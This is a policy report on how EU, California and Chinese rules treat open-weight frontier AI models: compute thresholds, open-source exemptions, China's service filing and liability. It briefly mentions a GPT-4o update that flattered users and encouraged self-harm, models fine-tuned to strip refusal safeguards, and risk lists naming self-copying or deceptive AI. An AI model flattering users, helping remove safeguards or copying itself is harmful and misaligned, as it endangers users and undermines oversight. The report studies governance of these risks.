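# Open-weight frontier models under EU, California and Chinese AI rules

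## What publishing model weights means and where a rule can act

Open-weight models are artificial intelligence (AI) models whose developers let anyone download the trained model. A trained model consists mostly of its weights, also called parameters, which are billions or even trillions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model, change it and pass it on without asking the developer. Nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, so a government has the most leverage over a release before the weights are published.

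Three sets of rules apply to these releases. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risk. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. China requires companies to file generative AI services with its internet regulator before offering them to the public. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce also proposed requiring companies to get government approval before sharing frontier AI models abroad, though open-source releases would be approved automatically. The three sets of rules differ in whether they can stop a dangerous release, delay it or only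 record it.

### Access, weights and licences

Developers choose how much of a model to release, and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice as a gradient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, lists the steps in a table. Google kept its Flamingo model fully closed. Midjourney lets people use its image generator only through its own interface. Anthropic sells access to Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model and receive replies, and OpenAI has let API customers adapt GPT-5 to their own needs. In all these cases the weights stay on machines the developer controls, but users can download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4. A few projects also publish training data and code.

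Customers can use Amazon's Ergo model through the company's cloud service, Bedrock, or download its weights from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Bedrock customers send their text to Amazon's machines, where Amazon can filter it, log it or close the account. Once customers download the weights, Amazon has no part in how they use the model.

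People often call all downloadable models "open source", which is misleading. People's Daily explains in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that, for AI, the term mostly means open weights. In software, an open-source licence lets users use and alter a program almost freely, and the source code comes with it. Meta's Llama models have restrictive licence terms and come without training code, so they are open-weight but, by the usual understanding, not open source.

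The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* limit the Act's open-source relief to models whose licence allows free access, use, modification and distribution. The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. A model does not qualify if its licence requires payment from businesses, even if it is free for academics, or requires payment above a certain scale of use. A model also does not qualify if users can reach it only on the provider's own paid or advertising-funded site. Selling optional support does not disqualify a model. The EU's definition of open source is therefore narrower than "open-weight", but it is looser than the one many software developers hold because it does not require publishing the training data.

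Licences also change from one release to the next. Meinhardt and colleagues found Chinese developers moving to more permissive terms. Alibaba, for example, limited some versions of its 2024 model Qwen 2.5 to research, then released Qwen3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in 2025. By October 2026, Brand and Lambert saw the wider field moving the other way, towards custom licences that exclude some users, though DeepSeek kept the very permissive MIT licence. A company can therefore qualify for the EU's relief with one model and not with the next.

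### What a developer gives up

Developers of closed models rely heavily on safeguards outside the model, such as input and output filters, customer identity checks and staff who look for misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why few of these safeguards still work once the weights are published. A developer can release filters with the weights, but whoever runs the model can switch them off. Requests don't pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can't monitor them and has no accounts to suspend.

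A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 and which users were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have posted a corrected file and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to, and products that others had already built on the model would have kept the flaw.

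Safeguards inside the model last longer, but not reliably. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training, known as fine-tuning, can weaken or remove this behavior, sometimes by accident. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that, with enough effort and data, someone can undo the safeguards of any model, and that resistant designs can only make this harder.

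Developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, and that loss also makes the benefits possible. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can examine the model's internals, and speakers of a language that large firms neglect can adapt the model to it. A release cannot be reversed, which does little harm when the model cannot do much damage but matters more as capability grows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an expert agenda, treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest, because a release in one country reaches all the others.

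### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro on 13 August 2026, and Alibaba published Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B the same day, the first time it had released the weights of a model from its top "Max" tier (Lv, 2026, *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*). Moonshot AI followed in November with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open-weight model by number of parameters. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) has GLM-5.3, and MiniMax has H3.

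Mistral is the main European publisher, with Mistral Large 4. Among American companies, Meta released Muse Glimmer in August and has since released the weights of a version of its flagship, Muse Spark. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models of 2025 were its first open weights since GPT-2 in 2019.

How these models compare with closed ones depends on the task. Amazon (2026) published comparisons when Ergo launched. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% of tasks, ahead of two leading closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (71.2%). On a test of scientific computing, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9% and Kimi 35.7%. Amazon ran most of these tests itself and had a product to sell, but a rival's open model scored higher than its own. A rule written for "the most capable models" now has to cover models whose weights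 can be downloaded.

### Counting training compute

Lawmakers needed a way to single out those models before anyone had tested them, and they settled on training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate it from the training plan. For a standard language model the Commission's guidelines give the approximation

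C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. The six comes from the way training works. For each token the model makes a forward pass to produce a prediction, at a cost of roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and a backward pass to work out the correction, at roughly four.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro makes a good worked case because it lands so near a legal line. DeepSeek-AI's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives it 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and 33 trillion tokens of initial training. Designs of this kind, called mixture-of-experts, send each token through a small part of the network, so the active parameters are the ones to count. *Thomson* (2026), another developer's report, applies the Commission's formula in the same way.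 The sum is

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. V4-Pro's initial training comes to 97% of that. (Someone who multiplied by all 1.6 trillion parameters would get about 3.2 × 10²⁶, over thirty times too much.)

The EU total also includes computation used for later stages such as fine-tuning and for making private synthetic training data, so a further 3% would put the model over the threshold. DeepSeek did a good deal of later training, but some of it may not count. It trained separate specialist models and then distilled them into one, which learned from their outputs, and the Commission lets providers leave out the training of such parent models. The Commission also accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so whether V4-Pro is over the threshold may depend on how DeepSeek counts its computation.

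The scale below shows the thresholds and some known models. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

| Training compute (FLOP) | What lies there |
|---|---|
| 10²³ | Above this, the EU generally treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose |
| 4.6 × 10²³ | Thomson-1.0-Large |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 |
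| 9.7 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, initial training only |
| 10²⁵ | Above this, the EU presumes systemic risk |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1-405B |
| 10²⁶ | Above this, SB 53 treats the developer as a frontier developer |

California's threshold of 10²⁶ is ten times the EU's upper threshold of 10²⁵. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that about 30 public models were above 10²⁵ and two were above 10²⁶ in April 2025. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 and 81, respectively.

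### Where a rule can act

A rule could apply to a model at seven points: training, storage of the finished weights, the decision to release them, the release itself, hosting, modification by others, and use. Until the release, one company has the only authorised copy.

A rule at the training stage can affect what the model knows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. Casper and colleagues are more guarded. They report that filtering has sharply reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, but that one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss had no useful effect. Hacking knowledge is harder still to filter out, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Moonshot nevertheless said that it had cut hacking data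 before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Enforcement at this stage also depends on knowing that training is under way. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that about $31 million of hardware, split into clusters too small for any proposed registration scheme to catch, would be enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

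Storage matters because a thief could publish weights that the developer meant to keep private, bypassing every later check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but assessed that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

A regulator's best time to act is when the developer is deciding whether to release the model, because testers can examine it and nobody outside has it yet. Tests have to cover what a hostile user could turn the model into as well as the version the developer intends to ship. For gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions to misbehave and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that release should depend on concrete criteria of this sort and be postponed where a model fails them. People disagree about what the criteria should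 be. Many favour marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and public information already allow. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large increase in danger.

Uploading weights to a public site is quick, but a rule can require documents, a notice or a licence first. Export controls apply at this point, before the upload. Some developers also leave a gap between launching a model and releasing its weights, which a regulator could use. Constantin reported the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) followed on 5 November. Casper and colleagues see a stage of limited access like this as a chance to spot unexpected uses while the developer can still change its plans.

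Once the weights are published, a rule has to act on copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which hinders casual misusers, but determined ones can find another copy or already have one.

When several people modify and distribute a model, it can be unclear who should be held responsible for harm that the original developer did not intend. One person may fine-tune the model in one country, a second may merge it with another model elsewhere, and a third may offer the result to customers. Researchers are working on ways to mark weights so that investigators can trace a variant to its source, but further modification can erase the marks.

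Rules on use, such as China's filing duty, reach whoever offers the model to others. A cloud company that serves a model to thousands of customers is easy to find, but private use is not. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source shows everywhere open models run. The best available indicators are download counts and traffic on shared services, and the traffic figures leave out copies running on people's own hardware.

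## How Europe exempted open-source models but not the most capable ones, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. It would have regulated AI systems by their intended purpose. Software that ranks job applicants would have to meet strict requirements, because hiring decisions affect people's lives, while a spam filter would face very few. Language models don't fit this scheme, because the same model can write a cover letter, rank job applicants or draft a phishing email, and its developer cannot know in advance which a user will want. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), a study of the Act's political choices, attributes the later change of approach to ChatGPT.

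### What each side wanted in 2023

According to European Sources Online, the Council of the EU, in which the national governments sit, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, adding duties for providers of "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that can serve many different tasks. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023), on the legal blog Inside Privacy, called these duties perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

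Parliament's text was unclear about open source. Article 28b applied the new duties to foundation models under any licence, including free and open-source ones, but Recital 12b suggested that a developer who merely posts open-source components on a public repository has not placed them on the market. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for an EU law, guide its interpretation but create no duties of their own. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* pointed out the conflict. It also objected that Article 28b was too vague to follow, using the word "appropriate" six times, and would impose the same duties on a developer who had only uploaded a model as on one who had deployed it at scale.

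Stability AI, which makes the open image generator Stable Diffusion, thought the recital gave little protection because the binding text of Article 2 excluded models from Parliament's open-source exemption. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, it asked lawmakers to regulate only models above some level of capability and versatility. Creative Commons, in *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* (2023), wanted no duties to apply to publishing a model in a public repository, but accepted that companies building on a model need enough information about it to deal with possible risks.

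The largest member states wanted less regulation of models, open or closed. *Taxonomy to Regulation* records that Europe's "big players" pushed to leave general-purpose models out of the Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation for foundation models through codes of conduct.

Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament kept binding duties for models, but the compromise split those duties into two levels. All providers of general-purpose models must document their models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable class, must also test them for dangers and reduce the risks. The deal exempted open-source developers from some of the documentation duties but from none of the additional duties for systemic-risk models. An early wording of the exemption, in Algolia's *Article 52c*, already left the copyright and training-data duties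 in place. Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

### What open-source developers need not do

The Act covers general-purpose models however the provider places them on the market, and the Commission counts offering a download as one way of doing so, according to its *General FAQ*. A developer who uploads weights to Hugging Face therefore becomes a provider. Creative Commons had asked for a rule under which publication alone would trigger no obligations, but the Act did not keep that rule for general-purpose models.

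Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties:

- It must keep technical documentation of the model, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office (the Commission's AI department) or national authorities on request.
- It must give companies that want to build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.
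- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect authors' refusals to let others mine their work for data.
- It must publish a summary of the content it used for training, following the AI Office's template.

Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from the two documentation duties if their licence and published information meet the EU's definition. Their providers must still have a copyright policy, provide a training-data summary and, under Article 53(3), cooperate with the authorities.

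Article 54 also requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Article 54(6) exempts providers of open-source models from this duty, again unless the models pose systemic risk.

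This last exemption matters more now than it may have seemed to in 2023, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. If one of these models counts as open source and poses no systemic risk, the Commission may have no contact in the EU and would have to pursue the developer in Hangzhou or Beijing.

| Duty | Closed model, or open weights under a restrictive licence | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
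|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

### The reasons for the exemption and for its limit

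The legislators' economic reason, given in recital 102, was that openly shared software, data and models can contribute to research, innovation and growth. They also treated a model as highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. Anyone can download such a model to find out what it does, so the developer has less need to describe it. In recital 104 they acknowledged that publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what it was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright, so they kept the duties covering training data and copyright.

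Published weights are also an imperfect substitute for the documents. The technical documentation has to describe how the developer tested the model and what it found, and nobody can learn that from the weights. A large laboratory can run its own tests, but a small company building a product on the model often can't, which is the position that worried Creative Commons in 2023. Some developers publish this kind of information voluntarily, as DeepSeek did in its technical report on V4.

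Critics fault the relief for different reasons. inno3's *Open Source and AI* finds that the Act's wording reflects a narrow interpretation of "open source" AI. *Taxonomy to Regulation* argues that the exceptions weaken the Act and leave room for malicious use. Restoring the two documents would do little to prevent such use, because a file describing a model's tests does not stop anyone from fine-tuning the model to cause harm. Duties to assess and reduce risk could do more, but the Act reserves them for the upper class of models, whatever the licence, so the threshold for that class is the most important choice for safety.

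Under recital 104, transparency and an open-source licence are not sufficient reason to exempt models in that class from the Act's duties. Recital 110 lists dangers including easier access to chemical and biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves. It adds that the risk depends partly on how a developer releases a model and on whether others can remove its guardrails. Publishing the weights may well help outside researchers discover a dangerous ability sooner, but it also gives everyone else access to that ability.

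Open developers could reasonably complain that the rules were uncertain. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) welcomed the Act's limits on what open-source providers owe for downstream misuse and its recognition of open-source AI's economic benefits. It also described the systemic-risk criterion as intentionally vague so that it could be adapted as the technology progresses. A developer could therefore plan a release under the exemption and later find that it no longer applied.

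### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them, so the burden of proof falls on the provider.

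The legislators called compute one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities at the time, and described the threshold as an initial one that the Commission should adjust and supplement with benchmarks. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. In July 2026 the threshold was still the original figure, and no benchmark had been added to it.

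The definition moves with the frontier but the threshold is fixed, so they no longer cover the same models. In 2024, *Taxonomy to Regulation* predicted that the threshold would catch only the most advanced models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, but dozens of models have passed it since. The threshold can also miss a capable model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose initial training falls just short of it. A model below the threshold that matches the most advanced models still has high-impact capabilities under the definition, but without an agreed benchmark, its provider can easily argue that it does not.

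Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will meet it. Developers reserve computing capacity in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the condition. A developer that commits on 1 March to a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP must notify by 15 March, even if the model will not be finished until summer. The legislators explained in recital 112 that early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because complying may be harder after the release.

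When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments are not well enough supported, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the systemic-risk class. An open licence is unlikely to help the provider's case, given recital 104, and removable guardrails may weaken it. The Commission gets time to ask questions, but Article 52 does not make the provider wait for an answer before releasing the model.

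EuroProspects criticises this design because providers declare their own open-source status and compute figures, and regulators lack the tools to verify them independently. The criticism is stronger for compute than for the licence, which anyone can read. Published weights show how many parameters a model has, but the number of training tokens is known only if the developer discloses it. Technical documentation would normally record the training compute, but Article 53(2) lets open-source developers skip it. A developer just under the threshold can therefore claim the exemption without having to keep the record that would best show whether it qualifies.

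The Commission doesn't have to accept the provider's view. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider: parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and reach. The Commission presumes wide reach once a provider has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That test suits a paid API better than a download, because people who copy weights do not normally register with the developer, so a widely copied open model could have almost no registered users. The capability criteria work for both. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and the Commission must publish a list of the models in the class.

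Designation has another gap because it applies only to general-purpose models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines a model that works with proteins. It warns that releasing such a model could make biological weapons easier to develop, and notes that restricting access is a typical remedy. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input, but the paper concludes that classifying ESM3 does not seem possible under the current rules, partly because the Act's wording is ambiguous and partly because the Commission interprets it narrowly in its guidelines. Even if the Commission lowered the compute threshold tenfold, a specialised model of this kind might still not be covered.

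### What systemic risk adds

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that could arise from the model's development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply.

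Article 55 does not set a date for the evaluation. In recital 114 the legislators asked for it "in particular" before a model's first placing on the market, and for providers to keep assessing and reducing risk throughout the model's life. Developers of open models have to do nearly all the useful work under Article 55 before the upload, because they cannot control the copies that others run.

The duty to mitigate could amount to a duty not to publish if no safeguard that survives release would reduce the risk enough. Article 55 does not state this and leaves the decision to the provider. The Commission can penalise a wrong decision or order a recall, but no official has to approve a release in advance.

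### Open-source systems and the 2026 amendments

Article 2(12), a separate provision, often causes confusion because its wording is much broader. With some exceptions, it exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the whole Act. A system is a finished application, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, and a model is one component of it. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited" because it does not cover prohibited or high-risk systems. The exemption also does not relieve providers of general-purpose models of their obligations under Articles 53 to 55. A hobbyist's open-source writing assistant may therefore fall outside the Act while the model inside it is still covered. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists a further exemption in Article 25(4), under which people who publish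 open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose models, do not have to sign agreements with makers of high-risk systems.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change Articles 51 to 55 or Article 2(12). The Commission now assesses codes of practice and publishes its findings, but it can no longer use an implementing act to give a code general legal validity.

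The omnibus does affect open releases through a new prohibition that applies from 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems meant to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably produce such material without significant technical modification. The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover prohibited systems. Providers have a duty to correct misuse, but the legislators allowed for open-source releases by requiring measures that are reasonable given how the provider distributes the system. They did not settle whether fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards counts as a significant technical modification. If it does, a developer that releases a system with working safeguards would not breach the ban merely because others can later remove them.

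## How China came to regulate public AI services and not published weights, 2023 to 2025

China issued binding rules for generative AI in the summer of 2023, while the EU was still debating foundation models. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April. On 10 July, the CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. The measures apply to whoever offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, and a developer can publish weights without offering such a service. In the EU, by contrast, a developer that uploads a general-purpose model becomes a provider with legal duties.

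### From the April draft to the July text

Article 2 of the draft could be read in two ways. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated it as applying to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as to public services. The Chinese sentence can also be read more narrowly, as binding developers only if they go on to serve the public. A laboratory that trained and published models could not be sure which reading the CAC would adopt.

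The final text, available in English in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), removed most of that doubt. Article 2 covers the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the mainland public. It excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop and use the technology but have not offered such services to that public.

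Article 22 classes models as "generative AI technology" and defines a provider as a person or organisation that uses the technology to provide services, including through programmable interfaces "and other means". Someone who uploads weights supplies the technology, but the file generates nothing until somebody runs it. No article mentions published weights, though the words "other means" leave regulators some room to argue that uploading them counts as providing a service.

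The regulators also softened the duties of service providers. The draft would have required every provider to submit a security assessment to the CAC and register its algorithm before serving the public. Article 17 of the final text requires this only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", the official phrase for services that could shape what people think or help them organise. The draft would also have made providers ensure that their training data were accurate, while the final text calls for effective measures to improve the data. *China* (Library of Congress, 2023), a comparison of the two texts, notes that the regulators dropped a rule that users register under their real identities and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The law firm Han Kun (2023) saw more tolerance for immature services and more emphasis on innovation in the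 final text.

### What a company files and what officials test

Article 17 does not describe the filing procedure in detail. Bit Wise reconstructed it in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. Companies go through two procedures. The older one, algorithm registration, is largely a formality. It dates from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company register up to ten working days after launch. The CAC then added a second, much harder filing for generative models that the public can use.

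For the second filing a company deals with the CAC's office in its province. It hands over five attachments:

- a report on its own security assessment
- its service agreement with users
- its rules for the staff who label training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions

The company also opens test accounts so that officials can question the model before launch. Some lawyers said the CAC hires outside agencies for this testing. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company fine-tunes the model and the officials test it again, sometimes several times. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or forward the papers to Beijing, and the procedure kept changing.

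Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cited lawyers who described companies as merely registering their assessments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, considered it closer to licensing, because officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. The repeated rounds of testing support Sheehan's view. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, but it may have to keep doing so for a long time. Chinese officials can therefore delay a public chatbot indefinitely, a power the EU's notification procedure does not give the Commission.

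Many companies get through the filing process. The number of filed generative AI services rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025) and 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026).

The tests focus on content. A national standard, in force since 1 November 2025 and available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), sets out how providers should assess themselves. The standard is only recommended, but it supports the filing work. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax helped draft it. Its appendix lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and moral content, such as inciting subversion, harming the national image or spreading pornography, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations,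 individual rights, and accuracy in sensitive services such as medicine.

A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others. The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 questions, of which 850 (about three quarters) are on politics or discrimination. The provider tests the model on at least 1,000 of its questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, the latter on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second.

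NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, says provincial offices often want more than the minimum. It advises preparing 5,000 to 10,000 questions and showing a refusal rate of 97%, according to Bit Wise in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. But the 2024 draft of the standard, which set the same kind of test, did not require adversarial testing.

The national standard's list of 31 risks does not include cyberattacks or weapons by name. An examiner could fit some of these under "endangering national security", but a model could pass every required question without being asked about a pathogen. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2024), the February 2024 technical document that the standard later built on, contained a passage telling providers to watch for AI that might write malware, help make biological or chemical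 weapons, deceive people or copy itself. The document included no test for these risks, and the standard's drafters removed the passage three months later.

The 90% pass rate applies to the model's output before any filter alters it. A company therefore has to train the model to give acceptable answers and cannot rely on its app to block bad ones. If the company later publishes the same weights, they keep the effects of this training, though most of it concerns political content and anyone can undo it by fine-tuning.

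### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

The Interim Measures required DeepSeek to file its public service but did not apply to its publication of model weights. The service was among the 346 that had completed filing by 31 March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model under the MIT licence on 20 January 2025. The same distinction applies to Alibaba, which serves Qwen to the Chinese public and also uploads the model's weights. The Measures apply to anyone else using either company's weights only if they serve the mainland public.

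| Use of a DeepSeek model | Duty under the Chinese rules on public services |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek offers it to the mainland public as a chatbot | Security assessment and filing |
| DeepSeek uploads the weights to Hugging Face | None |
| A Chinese company's public app calls the filed model through an API | Registration with the local cyberspace office |
| A Chinese company fine-tunes the weights and offers its own public chatbot | The company's own assessment and filing |
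| A Chinese hospital or ministry runs the weights for its own staff | None |
| Someone abroad runs the weights for users abroad | None |

Internal use can be widespread. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March 2025 report that at least 72 local government agencies had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems.

Bit Wise expected some companies to launch products overseas while they waited for filing results at home. Developers could also publish weights during that wait. If officials sent a chatbot back for more fine-tuning, nothing in the Interim Measures would stop the developer from immediately uploading the model without those changes.

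The older rules on synthetic media come a little closer to covering the supply of models, because they also require companies that provide "technology support" to register. Baidu, for example, has one registration for its consumer chatbot, Ernie, and another for the products it sells to businesses. Even if the CAC treated a publisher of weights as a provider of technology support, the publisher would mainly have to complete the simple algorithm registration.

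### How the rules still touch open models

A clause in the February 2024 technical document required any provider that built its service on someone else's foundation model to use one that had completed filing. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign open models such as Meta's Llama 3, but some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still fine-tune an unfiled model enough to get the result through its own filing. The May 2024 draft of the national standard dropped the clause, and the requirements of the 2025 standard do not include it.

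A developer that wants Chinese companies to build public products on its model still has a good reason to file it, because an app that directly calls a filed model needs only a local registration. By the end of 2025, 435 apps or functions had registered this way. Article 7 of the Interim Measures still requires providers to use foundation models from lawful sources.

A Beijing notice that Webull (2025) carried on 31 December 2025 told operators of AI apps to prominently show users the name and filing number of the model the app runs on, and to label AI-generated content.

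The 2025 standard also covers models that run on a user's own device, where the provider cannot monitor every exchange. The user must activate the service through an official channel. The device must carry a safety module that checks outputs against keyword lists and keeps logs, and the provider must send it updates. These rules are written for providers that stay connected to their customers, so someone who downloads only the weights does not get the module.

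Courts have also begun to decide who is liable when a modified open model causes harm. Just Security's *Open Questions for China’s Open-Source AI Regulation* describes a February 2025 ruling by the Hangzhou Internet Court on a platform that offered LoRA models, small sets of extra weights that adapt a larger model to a particular style or character. Users had generated images very like Ultraman, a Japanese superhero to which the plaintiff held exclusive rights. The court found the platform liable for contributory infringement because it had not taken adequate care to prevent the copying. The court took into account that the platform served end users directly, had modified the open model for specific uses and earned money from the results.

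That reasoning puts more responsibility on companies that adapt a model for sale than on the developer that first published it, which gives those companies a motive to check what they build on. It does little about a user who adapts a model in private and earns nothing from it. The case was also about copyright, where a court can order payment after the harm, and payment would be a poor remedy for a biological attack.

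### Why Beijing left weights alone

The case for regulating services is that their operators can control them. Alibaba argued in a white paper that the risk of bad content comes largely from users' malicious prompts and that controlling users is among the most effective remedies. In April 2024 the company asked regulators to loosen restrictions on training data and put more of them on outputs. On this view, the state loses little by leaving the publication of weights unregulated, because anyone who uses them to offer a mass service in China has to file that service with regulators.

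The argument works well for the CAC's main concern, what the Chinese public reads, because reaching millions of people requires a service. It works poorly for hacking or weapons, where one person with a private copy of a model can do the damage.

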